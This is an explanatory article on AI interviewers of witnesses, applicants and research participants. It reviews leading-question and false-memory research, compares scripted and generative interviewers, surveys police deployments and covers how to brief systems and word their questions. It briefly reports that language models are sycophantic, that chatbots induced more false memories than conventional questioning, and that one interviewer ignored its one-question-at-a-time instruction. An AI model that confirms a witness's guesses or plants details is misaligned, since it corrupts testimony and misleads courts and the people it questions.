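# AI Interviewers and the Shaping of Human Testimony

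## How an interviewer can change what a person says

A leading question supplies information the person has not given or signals which answer the interviewer wants. An interviewer who asks a witness "How fast was the white car going when it ran the stop sign?" has told the witness that there was a stop sign and that the car ran it, though the witness may have noticed neither. The example comes from *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, in which the psychologist Loftus (1975) showed films of car accidents and classroom disruptions to 490 people over four experiments. Questions that assumed an object was present made people more likely to report later that they had seen it, even when it was not in the film.

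An AI interviewer is software that asks a person questions and records the answers, by text, by voice or through an animated face. A scripted interviewer uses questions and replies fixed in advance. In a generative interviewer, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce language in response to instructions and conversation) composes the questions or replies during the interview. Psychologists have spent some fifty years studying how human interviewers distort what people tell them, and most of what anyone can say about the risks of AI interviewers starts from that work.

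A person's account is what they report about an event or about themselves, and it becomes testimony when it may serve as evidence. An interviewer can change the memory behind the account, so that a witness who saw no stop sign now remembers one. An interviewer can also change what the witness is willing to report. A man who remembers no stop sign agrees that there was one because the officer seems to know, and a woman who remembers her brother at the wheel leaves him out because the officer sounds hostile. The change can also occur in the written record, as when the witness says "I suppose it didn't stop" and the statement reads "the car ran the stop sign". A full recording reveals errors in the written record, and a second, gentler interview may recover something the witness held back. Neither restores a memory that the first interview altered, and the witness may not realize that the memory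 is wrong.

### Memory as reconstruction

Questions can affect what a person remembers because people reconstruct an event from parts when they remember it. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* that these parts include traces of what the person saw and heard, but also earlier thoughts, general knowledge, inferences and expectations. The person recalls a single scene, with nothing in it to show where each part came from.

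People therefore have to judge where a remembered detail came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. They rely largely on how the memory feels. A detail that comes to mind easily, with colour and sound, seems witnessed, while one that took effort to bring to mind seems imagined. This usually works, but it fails when a detail from a question or a newspaper has become as vivid and easy to recall as one the person witnessed. Mistaking something heard, read or imagined for something witnessed is called a source-monitoring error.

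Such errors are a main explanation of the misinformation effect, the change in a person's report of an event after they encounter false information about it. In hundreds of experiments, researchers have shown people an event, given some of them a false detail, then tested everyone on the original event. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, includes examples of people who remembered a yield sign instead of a stop sign and a brown jacket instead of a green one. The false detail may come from a question, another witness or the news, and an account that includes it is contaminated.

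False information is more likely to contaminate a memory when it comes long after the event, because the original memory has faded and the person is less able to notice the mismatch. Repetition also increases the risk. In one experiment that Loftus and colleagues describe, people watched a film of a burglary and then answered questions that included the same false details either once or three times, and three exposures produced more errors. Warning people helps, most reliably before they encounter the false information. Even people with exceptionally detailed recall of their own lives accepted misinformation as often as everyone else.

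### One verb and some broken glass

The best-known demonstration has two parts. In the first, Loftus and Palmer (1974, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and then filled in a questionnaire. Nine students read a question about how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Each of the other four groups of nine read a different verb in place of "hit", and the average speed estimate varied with the verb.

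| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| contacted | 31.8 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| smashed | 40.8 |

The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two at 40 mph. The actual speed had little effect on the estimates, so the verb in the question could easily influence them.

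Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. The verb may have influenced the answer of a student who was unsure whether to say 30 or 40, without changing the memory. Or it may have changed the memory itself, so that the student now recalled a harder crash. They then showed 150 new students a film that included a four-second accident. The speed question used "smashed" for fifty students and "hit" for another fifty, and the remaining fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, all of them answered ten more questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" There was no broken glass in the film, but sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed.

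If the verb had only changed the number students gave for the speed, it should not have led them to report broken glass a week later. The higher speed estimates don't explain all of the effect either. Among students who had put the speed at 6 to 10 mph, 27 percent of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9 percent of the "hit" group. Still, the result is weaker than its fame suggests. Two thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said there was no glass, and a student who remembered reading about a smash could have reasoned that there was probably glass and ticked "yes" without picturing any. Zwaan also reports, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, an account of preparations to repeat the study in about 20 languages, that Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of them were combining a real sound with a suggested smash.

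The speed effect has proved hard to repeat. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed 1,204 people online a nine-second crash and found no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". Other teams had reported failing to repeat the effect in 1978, 1988 and 2021. Holmes and colleagues did not retest the broken-glass question. In both of their experiments, though, the verb was more likely to have the expected effect on people who had written only a short description of the crash beforehand. This finding came from exploratory analysis, and people who wrote more may have watched more closely. It is consistent with the advice to let a person tell the whole story before asking about any part of it.

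So the effect of a single verb is weak support for a theory of interviewing, but there is much more evidence that leading questions in general affect what people report. In *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* (2016), a leading version of a question raised false reports of a stop sign from 15.8 to 54.5 percent when the scene demanded little attention, and from 30.8 to 88.5 percent when it demanded a lot. The students in the 1974 study read their questions on paper, so any effect came from the wording and not from an interviewer's voice, expression or uniform. An AI interviewer's wording could therefore influence answers too.

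### Events that never happened

In the experiments described so far, a question altered a detail in people's accounts of a real event. In memory implantation studies, researchers suggest a whole childhood event that never happened. They collect true stories from a participant's relative, add an invented one, and present them all as the relative's recollections. Over two or three sessions, they encourage the participant to remember, often by picturing the scene.

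Published rates of false recall among healthy young adults range from 0 to 65 percent. The zero came from a study that suggested an implausible event (an enema) and used a sibling as the interviewer instead of a trained researcher. Much of the remaining variation arises because laboratories counted false memories differently. Some accepted the words "I remember", while others required new details. To address this, Scoboria and colleagues rated 423 transcripts from eight studies by one standard. The false events included a hot-air balloon ride and spilling a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. To count as a false memory, a report had to include at least moderate acceptance of the event, some detail beyond what the researchers had suggested, and some mental imagery. By that standard, 30.4 percent of participants formed a false memory. Another 23 percent accepted to some degree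 that the event had happened but did not appear to remember it. The rate of false memories was 46.1 percent when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no doctored photograph.

In the original 1995 study, researchers falsely told 24 people that they had once been lost in a shopping mall, and a quarter of them later reported remembering it. *Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland. The interviewers were friendly and asked mostly open questions, but they also pressed participants with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". Coders found false memories in 15 percent of participants at the first written survey, 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second. Reports of true events also rose over the same stages, from 75 to 87 percent, so the repeated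 questioning seems to have increased both.

Most of the memories counted in the 35 percent were partial. When Murphy and colleagues asked the participants directly, only 14 percent said they remembered being lost, and another 52 percent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. Andrews and Brewin went back to the transcripts and argued that the true rate might be as low as 4 percent. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the dispute. Andrews and Brewin listed six core details of the invented story, such as crying and being found by an elderly woman, and found that people with supposed false memories recalled an average of 1.47 of them. About half of those people also described something that could have been a real episode of getting lost. Murphy, Loftus and their co-authors replied that false memories are normally built from scraps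 of real ones, and that counting details gives the participant's age the same weight as the fact of being lost.

The reply is persuasive that implantation can happen, but less persuasive about how often it does. For anyone running interviews, though, the 52 percent may be the more worrying figure, because those people had no memory of the event and would still have told the next person who asked that it took place.

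### Compliance and internalisation

A person can give a false answer through compliance or internalisation. Compliance is going along with an interviewer while privately disagreeing or being unsure. Internalisation is coming to believe or remember what the interviewer suggested. A witness who wrongly says "Yes, it ran the stop sign" may now picture the sign, or she may picture nothing and say yes because the officer seems to know or because she wants to go home. The transcript is the same in both cases, but a compliant witness may take the answer back once the pressure is off, while one who has internalised it will repeat it in good faith to a lawyer, a jury and her family.

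Scoboria and colleagues did not accept "I remember" as proof of a memory. They compared it to "I confess", which people also sometimes say without believing it. Their raters looked for details the researchers had never supplied, on the theory that someone who is only being agreeable has little reason to add any.

Experimenters can also penalize compliance. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) showed people a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, then gave them statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which misdescribed a traffic sign. On a test with two options, people given the false description picked the correct sign less often than the others. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four options and had people bet points according to their confidence, which gave anyone with private doubts a reason to act on them.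 The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance probably explains some of the original errors but not all of them.

Agreeing out of politeness can also lead to a false memory. Drouin and colleagues describe a model in which a false memory requires a person to find the event plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then mistake that construction for experience. If someone agrees out of politeness and the interviewer then asks for details, that person may be partway through this process.

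Listeners often judge whether an answer is right by how confident the person sounds. That works only while the confidence comes from the memory. Suppose a witness says that the car was silver, maybe, and the interviewer replies, "That fits with what we have." This is confirmatory feedback, which tells a person that their answer was right or agrees with other evidence. The witness now has a good reason to be confident, but that reason is unrelated to what she saw. She is being honest when she tells a court that she is certain. However, the only useful measure of her confidence is how sure she was before the feedback, which is available only if someone recorded it.

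Before such feedback, confidence can be quite informative. In the Irish study, participants whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated their willingness to testify about the false event at 3.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.7 for true events. But mock jurors who read the transcripts missed much of that doubt. They judged the speaker to be remembering the false event 39 percent of the time, while only 14 percent of participants said they remembered it.

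### Suggestion, persuasion and manipulation

Suggestion happens when an interviewer conveys a piece of information or an expectation and it finds its way into the answer. This can happen without intent, so "manipulation", which implies a culprit, is often the wrong word. An officer may say "smashed" because he has just seen the wreck. A generative interviewer can make a suggestion without any person choosing the words. It may ask about a brown jacket because its case summary mentions one, or endorse a witness's guess because language models tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, a tendency known as sycophancy. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI chatbots produced more false memories than conventional questioning did.

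Persuasion is an open attempt to change what someone believes or does by giving them reasons they can weigh. An interviewer who explains to a reluctant witness why her account matters is persuading her. Persuasion requires intent, because an attempt must have an aim. When software conducts the interview, the aim belongs to the operator, meaning the police force, employer or research team that decided what the interview should achieve.

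Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, such as falsely claiming that a friend has already talked or repeating a question until a tired person gives in. It is usually deliberate, and many people would use the word only for deliberate acts. But this definition concerns how the influence works on the person, so under it an operator can manipulate someone without intending to. An operator who keeps adjusting an interviewer to get longer answers and fewer refusals could end up with one that exploits loneliness or fatigue, though nobody asked for that. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't affect whether the account is reliable, since a witness can come to picture a stop sign as easily after an interviewer's slip of the tongue as after a trick.

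AI interviewers now question witnesses, job applicants and research participants, and a bad question can do different harm in each setting. If it alters a witness's memory, another person can lose their liberty, and the original memory is gone by the time anyone checks. The forensic psychologists Milne and May, writing in The Conversation in 2026, warn that problems with AI-conducted interviews may emerge only in court, long after the interviews. Job applicants talk mostly about themselves to an organisation that can refuse them a job, so the greater danger is that they may not feel able to speak freely or that the system may record their answers inaccurately. Research participants usually have little to lose personally, but the same interviewer may question thousands of them. If its wording is slanted, it can bias all their answers in the same direction, and a larger sample will not correct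 the error.

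## Deciding how much of an interview to give to a machine

An operator who wants software to do some of the interviewing has roughly four options. From most limited to least, they are a form that the witness fills in alone, a scripted interviewer, a large language model that suggests questions to a human interviewer, and a generative interviewer that works by itself. With the last option, no person screens the questions before the witness hears them.

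### Four ways to divide the work

Police forces already rely on forms. Victoria Police in Australia takes around 150,000 crime reports through its phone and online channels, and about a fifth of them arrive on an online form, according to iTnews' *Vic Police uses AI to reformat community-submitted crime reports*. A contact-centre worker still handles each form before it reaches officers. Witnesses can fill in a form at any hour, and they all get the same questions. The form cannot react to their answers, so they don't pick up hints from a reaction, but nobody asks them to explain an unclear sentence either.

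Forms also depend on people's patience for typing. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, tested four text-based reporting tools on people who had just watched a video. They excluded 33 of their 161 recruits for misunderstanding the task or answering the first question with a single sentence, but a detective may need information from witnesses like these.

The main advantage of a scripted interviewer is that a psychologist or a defence lawyer can read every question it could ask before any witness sees it. It also doesn't interrupt, and it stays equally careful through a full day of interviews. But if the script contains a leading question, every witness gets it. The interviewer also carries on as planned when a witness says something the script's writer did not foresee. Minhas and colleagues warn that their own chatbot could respond to the wrong word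 with an awkward follow-up question, and that it could not recognise someone who needed urgent help.

When a language model only suggests questions, a human interviewer is still there to notice distress and reject bad suggestions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists suggesting questions among 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years. Another is identifying which of the "points to prove" for an offence a witness statement has not yet covered. If a force combined the two, the software would suggest questions aimed at whatever the prosecution still lacks. It could easily suggest a leading question such as "Did he threaten you?"

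Milne and May think real-time prompts could instead help officers ask open, non-leading questions. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output over one's own judgement, which may lead an officer to read out a question he would never have asked unaided. This option also saves the officer little time, since he has to be there throughout.

A generative interviewer working alone offers the most, because it can follow up an unexpected answer and question a hundred people at the same time. But its instructions don't fully control what it asks. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers told a voice interviewer that ran on an OpenAI model to ask one question at a time, yet 28.7 percent of the turns in which it asked anything contained a question with several parts. The instructions were deliberately simple and the model dated from mid-2025, so a newer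 model with more careful instructions may do better. Multi-part questions did little harm in those interviews, which were about how people use AI tools. With a witness, a similar departure from instructions could produce a leading question or a reply that confirms the witness's guess, and nobody would find out until someone read the transcript.

### Why waiting for a human is also a risk

Despite these dangers, leaving every interview to a trained person has a drawback, because trained people are scarce and memory gets worse while a witness waits for one. Minhas and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which people interviewed three weeks after a simulated incident recalled about 43 percent fewer details than people interviewed immediately. During a wait that long, a witness can also pick up false details from the news or other witnesses.

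Recalling an event soon after it happens helps protect the memory. A new memory is unstable, and retrieving it before it stabilizes seems to strengthen it. An early account also records what the witness said before most outside information could reach them.

For this reason the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends a brief "initial account" interview at or near the scene. Officers cannot always conduct one, for instance when there are too many witnesses. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could conduct the interview in such cases. ChatCharlie is a scripted interviewer that asks questions modelled on the College's guidance, and the witness types the answers.

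Ninety adults from the general population watched a one-minute film in which two people rob a corner shop and run away, chased by the shopkeeper. Within ten minutes, 30 of them gave an initial account to ChatCharlie and another 30 gave one to a human interviewer, face to face, while the remaining 30 gave none. A week later, one interviewer questioned all 90 in person, first asking for everything they remembered and then asking more specific questions. The researchers scored the answers against a list of 111 items from the film. They counted a detail as an error if the witness described something in the film wrongly, such as the colour of a jacket, and as a confabulation if it was not in the film.

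| Initial account | Correct items a week later | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| In person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had given an early account to the chatbot recalled nearly 50% more than those who had given none, and those who had given one to a person recalled over a third more. Accuracy rose because people remembered more true details, while the number of mistakes hardly changed. Errors and confabulations together came to 7.4 per person after the chatbot, 6.0 after the human and 6.7 with no early account.

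Dando and Adam write that both groups with an initial account confabulated less than the group without one, but in their table the group without one has the lowest figure. Recalculating accuracy from the table's averages gives almost exactly the published percentages, so the table is probably right. If it is, the study provides no evidence that an early account makes people invent less.

Initial accounts given to the chatbot, ChatCharlie, contained an average of 37.0 correct items, about as many as the 39.5 in accounts given to a human. But with only 30 people in each group, the data are compatible with a human advantage of eight items or a chatbot advantage of three. In the later interview, once the interviewer moved on to specific questions, people who had started with the chatbot gave almost 60 percent more correct information than those who had started with a person, but they also made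 more errors.

People's confidence in what they had recalled did not predict their accuracy, either ten minutes after the film or a week later. At ten minutes, people who had talked to a human rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the chatbot group. A week later, the human-interview group was the least confident of the three. Each rating covered the whole account, however, so a witness's certainty about a single detail may still be informative.

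Dando and Adam's experiment shows that answering a fixed set of questions soon after an event helps people remember it. They do not describe planting any false information, so the experiment doesn't show how well ChatCharlie's witnesses would have resisted a misleading newspaper report, or what happens when the interviewer itself introduces a mistake. It also doesn't show whether a generative interviewer, whose questions aren't fixed in advance, would help memory in the same way.

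Early recall can also cause problems. Describing a face in words sometimes makes a witness worse at picking it out of a line-up later, and recalling some details can make related ones harder to retrieve. Dando and Adam did not test for either problem. If a case may depend on an identification, the operator should consider the risk to line-up performance when deciding whether an early interview needs to ask for a detailed description of the offender.

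### An earlier chatbot and the value of follow-up questions

The study by Minhas and colleagues gives more detail about the questions. Their chatbot used parts of the cognitive interview, a method psychologists developed to help cooperative witnesses remember more. The chatbot asked people to mentally recreate the scene and their feelings, then report everything, however trivial or incomplete.

Participants watched a video of less than two minutes in which a man at work presses a woman for a date and hints that her promotion depends on it. After a short unrelated task, they reported what had happened as if they were the woman. One group answered a single open question. A second group saw that question and a list of further ones, and a third got the same questions one by one from a basic chatbot. The fourth group's chatbot asked about words it picked out from their answers, as in "You referred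 to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." It used keyword-finding software and a decision tree, so it was much closer to a scripted interviewer than to a generative one.

| Tool | Correct items | Extra descriptive items | Incorrect items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with tailored follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

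Minhas and colleagues conclude that the tailored chatbot drew out more correct information than the other tools, by about four items on average, but that is roughly its lead over the single open question. It led the basic chatbot by two items and the questionnaire by just over one, and neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence for its advantage in descriptive details, such as what a person looked like, is much stronger. That advantage makes sense, because "tell me more about Mike" prompts description without adding anything the witness has not already said.

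The questionnaire produced twice as many incorrect items as the open question alone, perhaps because people who see a list of specific questions feel they should have an answer to each.

No human interviewer took part in this study and everyone reported within minutes, so the study cannot show how the chatbot compares with a police officer or whether it protects memory over time. Minhas and colleagues say that a well-made chatbot of this kind is "not prone to suggestibility", but they did not test this by trying to mislead participants. All Turtles paid for the research on behalf of Spot, a reporting chatbot that one of the three researchers had co-created. The researchers disclosed this and preregistered the study.

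### The interview that would really have taken place

The fair comparison for either chatbot is the interview that the witness would otherwise have had, not one by the best human interviewer, and many interviews are poor. Milne and May describe a 1992 study of over 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales, in which officers routinely made assumptions and looked to confirm them. A national evaluation in 2001 still found significant deficits, which later research has attributed to time pressure and organisational priorities as well as lack of training. A chatbot can wait while a witness talks, whereas even human interviewers who try to let a witness talk freely interrupt after only two to ten seconds on average, according to research that Minhas and colleagues cite.

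The human interviewers who were compared with ChatCharlie followed a protocol word for word, and independent coders checked a sample of their interviews. They were probably harder to match than a tired officer at the roadside would be.

A police force that buys a generative telephone interviewer cannot rely on ChatCharlie's results, just as it cannot judge its own officers by the most skilled interviewer in the country. It needs to compare the product on offer with the interviews its officers actually conduct, using the same kind of witnesses and the same delays.

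If forty people see a fight outside a pub and the police will need three weeks to reach them all, a short scripted interview that evening is likely to be much better than nothing. If there is one witness to a killing and a trained detective is free in an hour, the case for a machine is weak. A machine and a person can also each do part of the interviewing, as in the ChatCharlie experiment, where every participant went on to a full interview with a person. The best-supported arrangement is to have a scripted interviewer take a brief early account when no officer is available and a human conduct the detailed interview later.

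Children, trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities may need the interview divided differently between human and machine. Milne and May say that AI's effects on these witnesses are unknown and particularly urgent to understand. Dando and Adam suggest that some neurodivergent witnesses might prefer a chatbot, which a designer could adapt to them, but neither they nor Minhas and colleagues tested this.

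### Whether people tell a machine more

Another argument for machines is that people may tell them things they would hide from a person. Minhas and colleagues cite a US estimate that about 70 percent of harassment victims do not report it to their workplace. They list reasons employees keep quiet, including embarrassment and fear of retaliation, disbelief or judgement. With software, victims at least don't have to see a listener's reaction.

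In 2014 the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this idea by having people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things, tried less to present themselves well, and showed more sadness. The interviewer looked the same to both groups, so the difference came from the belief that no one was listening.

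That belief would be mistaken in a police interview, because an officer will read the answers, and a defence lawyer and a jury may read them too. A witness who understands this may be no more open with a machine than with a constable. If the operator encourages the witness to forget it, by stressing privacy and saying little about who will see the record, the operator is gaining extra disclosure by exploiting a misunderstanding, which is manipulation in the sense already described.

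More disclosure does not necessarily mean more truth. Lucas and colleagues measured how openly people talked, but could not check whether what they said was true. Without a human listener, someone may find it easier to admit to a shameful experience but also to exaggerate one, and a neighbour with a grudge may find it easier to make a false accusation. In the ChatCharlie study, where the researchers could check every detail, the chatbot initially obtained no more correct information than the human interviewers did. This is unsurprising, because a bystander to a shop robbery has little to be embarrassed about. The disclosure argument for using a machine is strongest where shame or fear keeps people silent, and an investigator can then check what they say against messages, records or other witnesses.

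### What police forces are buying

American police have used AI to take crime reports for several years. In Austin, Texas, the public can report non-emergency crimes to a system called Case Service by text, web, mobile or voice. According to American Police Beat's *Austin Police Department launches non-emergency artificial intelligence reporting system amid staffing shortage* (2023), officials said the system "conducts a full interview with the person filing a report".

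More police forces use AI to answer the phone. The Phoenix Police Department's *AI-Powered Call Triage Coming to Phoenix PD Non-Emergency Line* (August 2025) announced a conversational system that speaks 36 languages. Government Technology reports that a voice agent now answers and routes the San Diego County sheriff's non-emergency calls, up to 400,000 a year, while trained people still take emergency calls. Sorting calls is a more modest job than interviewing witnesses, but a caller may now first describe an event to software, and investigators would be wise to keep the recording.

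The company TRULEO sells something closer to a full witness interview. In July 2025 it announced two products for American police. The first lets an officer, for example at the scene of a car accident, direct a witness to a phone line, where AI asks the questions and writes a structured statement as the witness talks. The second is a substitute for knocking on doors. Detectives publish a phone number within a chosen area, and residents call or text anonymously to tell the AI what they saw. The software then filters the responses and highlights the leads it rates most promising. A detective could therefore miss a useful account because the software ranked it low, and anonymity may make it hard to question the witness again.

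TRULEO says that these interviews are consistent and free of fatigue and unconscious bias. The claim about fatigue is safe to accept, but the claim about bias needs testing, and the announcement includes no test results. Its one example of a police force benefiting from the company's software is not evidence about interviewing, because the Meskwaki Nation Police Department in Iowa used a tool for summarising case files in a ten-year-old disappearance.

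At least one named agency has since adopted a package that includes the interviews. KOOL 102.7's *Kershaw County Sheriff’s Office Becomes First in South Carolina* (2025) reports that the sheriff's investigators can use TRULEO to interview witnesses remotely and anonymously, and to review case files and body-camera footage. Sheriff Lee Boan welcomed the time it would save his small team. The announcement doesn't include the number of interviews or any outcomes. TRULEO's profile on Police1, a news site for American police, puts its customers at over 1,100 agencies, but that figure covers the whole platform, so it includes any agency that uses TRULEO only to write reports.

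The British government is spending heavily on police AI, but mostly on tasks other than interviewing. PoliceAI, a national centre for England and Wales, opened on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists its priorities for the first year, including assistants for case files and disclosure, analysis of CCTV, and trials of transcription and translation. Interviews conducted by AI are not on the list, and the government does not currently support using AI to answer emergency calls.

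The courts review by the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson has also encouraged the police to use AI. Milne and May say that his proposals extend to investigative interviewing. The measures listed in the overview of his *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) include AI tools to support charging decisions and summarise disclosure schedules. Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* also mentions police using AI to draft witness statements. Using AI to draft a statement can introduce errors, but a person still asks the questions.

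*Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II* calls Leveson's attention to safeguards "somewhat performative" given how much AI he recommends. It cites figures from his own sources that put the accuracy of AI translation tools at 80 percent for Spanish and 57 percent for Vietnamese. Newer systems may do better, but a police force that wants an AI interviewer because it speaks many languages should test it in each of them.

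In England and Wales, the chief officer of each police force decides whether to use an AI interviewer, within the limits of equality, data protection and other law. PoliceAI will test tools and advise, but it will not rule on whether using one is ethical. The government also plans a public register of what each AI tool does, why a force uses it and what risks it carries, and expects every chief constable to contribute.

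## Briefing the system and wording its questions

An AI interviewer works from the instructions its operator gives it, so the operator has to decide how much of the case to include before anyone words a question. The operator can include the whole case file, one sentence about the time and place, or nothing about the case, whereas a detective who has read the file cannot forget it before interviewing a witness.

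### What the interviewer should know about the case

Interviewers tend to ask about what they already believe. *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* (2021), a review article, describes an experiment with 120 preschool children, 90 of whom had been to a birthday party with a visitor. Each interviewer questioned four children, knowing only that the children had done something with a visitor. The first three had been at the party, so the interviewers expected the fourth, who had not, to describe a party too, and they asked about one. Sixty percent of the children who had missed the party said they had been there, and 85 percent of the interviewers concluded that all four children had attended.

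Those interviewers got their false belief from three children who had been at the party. A generative interviewer could go wrong in the same way if it carried one witness's answers into the next interview, so the operator should clear those answers before each new interview.

The same review describes an experiment closer to briefing a system with a case summary. A teacher and a social worker received a list of things that preschoolers had supposedly done in a play session, half of which had not happened. They repeatedly asked suggestive questions about the false activities, and the children agreed to about 30 percent of them, including some that involved touching. Some children who first said no later changed their answers.

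An accurate summary also causes problems. If the file mentions a bottle and the interviewer asks about a bottle, a witness who then reports one has added little evidence, but her statement will look like independent support for the file.

One remedy is a blind interviewer, one who knows nothing about the alleged event. In one mock-crime experiment, blind interviewers obtained more correct information than interviewers who had been accurately briefed. The only difference in their questioning was that blind interviewers were more likely to open with a non-suggestive question.

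*The delayed impact of informed versus blind interviewing on eyewitness memory* (2024) followed the effect for longer. Students watched a mock crime, other students interviewed them a week later, and the witnesses recalled the crime again a week after that. Witnesses who had talked to a blind interviewer remembered more than those whose interviewer had false information. They were also more accurate, but only when the researchers had warned the interviewers not to ask suggestive questions. A warning seems to work best alongside blinding and to be a poor substitute for it.

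Knowledge of a case does not always affect the questions. Miller (2022), in *An Empirical Test of Cognitive Bias*, gave potential jurors and child interviewers irrelevant background about an alleged victim. This information changed their decisions about the case but not the questions they listed for the child. However, neutral questions are easier to list at a desk than to think of during a conversation.

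The 2021 review does not endorse blinding, although it acknowledges that blind interviewers get more detailed and accurate accounts. A blind interviewer cannot notice that a child is contradicting what she told her teacher, and may still assume that most allegations are true. A blind interviewer may also miss questions that matter to the case. For example, if CCTV shows two men leaving by the back door, someone needs to find out whether the witness saw how people left.

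An operator can get most of both benefits from software by giving it information in stages. The system would start with only a neutral description of the occasion, such as "Saturday night outside the pub", and take as full an account as it could. The operator would save that account before giving the system a list of missing topics, such as "how people left" but not "the back door". A human could then ask any question that has to reveal something from the file. This plan is an inference from research on human interviewers. Even a topic can be a hint, since a question about weapons suggests that there was a weapon.

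A system can be briefed on the person it will interview while staying blind to what supposedly happened. *Children's needs during disclosures of abuse* argues that interviewers must understand a child's particular difficulties beforehand to address them. The Ministry of Justice's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023), the official guidance for England and Wales, suggests finding out what name a child prefers, how the child uses language and whether he or she understands time. If anyone needs to explore the allegation itself before the interview, *Pre Interview Contact*, guidance from the Scottish councils' association COSLA, recommends that someone other than the interviewer do it.

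The people who write the brief may also favour one explanation, although the College of Policing says that investigators must not approach any interview with prejudice. A language model may help by suggesting other explanations. In *Pre-interview hypothesis generation* (2025), 21 experts on child abuse investigations, 60 psychologists, 60 laypeople and two language models proposed explanations for written cases. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, produced more explanations than the humans did, and they were more specific and comprehensive. A longer list makes it harder to fixate on one explanation, but an interviewer could suggest any of the listed explanations to a child. It is safer to give the list only to the investigators, who can check which explanations the finished account rules out, and not to the system asking the questions.

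### Five kinds of question

*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ranks question types by how much they leave to the person being interviewed, from most to least. The table applies this ranking to questions about a fight outside a pub.

| Type | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me everything that happened." | The longest, most detailed and most accurate answers |
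| Cued invitation | "You said a man fell. Tell me more about that." | More detail on one point, based on the person's own words |
| Directive | "Where were you standing?" | More focused answers, generally accurate |
| Option-posing | "Was it a bottle or a glass?" | Very brief answers, with more guessing and agreeing |
| Suggestive | "He hit him with the bottle, didn't he?" | The highest risk of false details, in this interview and later ones |

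According to *Automated Question Type Coding Of Forensic Interviews And Trial Testimony* (2025), the main protocols for interviewing children agree that interviewers should use as many open invitations as possible, turn to "who", "what" and "where" questions for specific details, and keep option-posing questions to a minimum.

Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, explain that an open question makes a child retrieve a memory, while a yes/no question only requires the child to recognise the more familiar option. Recognition is easier, so children guess more and say "I don't know" less with yes/no questions. Polite wording can turn an open question into a closed one. Adults understand "Could you tell me what happened?" as a request, but a child may just say yes.

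Whether a question is leading depends on what the witness has already said as well as on how the question is worded. "What colour was his hat?" is a directive question, but it is leading if the witness has not mentioned a hat, because she learns of the hat from the question. "Tell me about the bottle" is worded as an invitation, but it is also leading if she has not mentioned a bottle.

Open questions do not guarantee accurate answers either. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, children gave more correct details per recommended question than per question of other kinds (1.58 compared with 0.97), but also made more errors (0.18 compared with 0.12). Errors therefore made up about 10 percent of the details after recommended questions and 11 percent after the others. However, over nine in ten of the recommended questions were directive, so this comparison provides little evidence about open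 invitations.

### The cognitive interview

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman created the cognitive interview, which builds on the same principle. Minhas and colleagues partly adapted it for their chatbot.

The interviewer begins by building rapport and explaining that the witness has the information, should do most of the talking, and should say when she doesn't know something rather than guess. Next, the interviewer asks her to mentally return to the scene and think about where she was, what she could hear and how she felt. These details can cue the rest of the memory.

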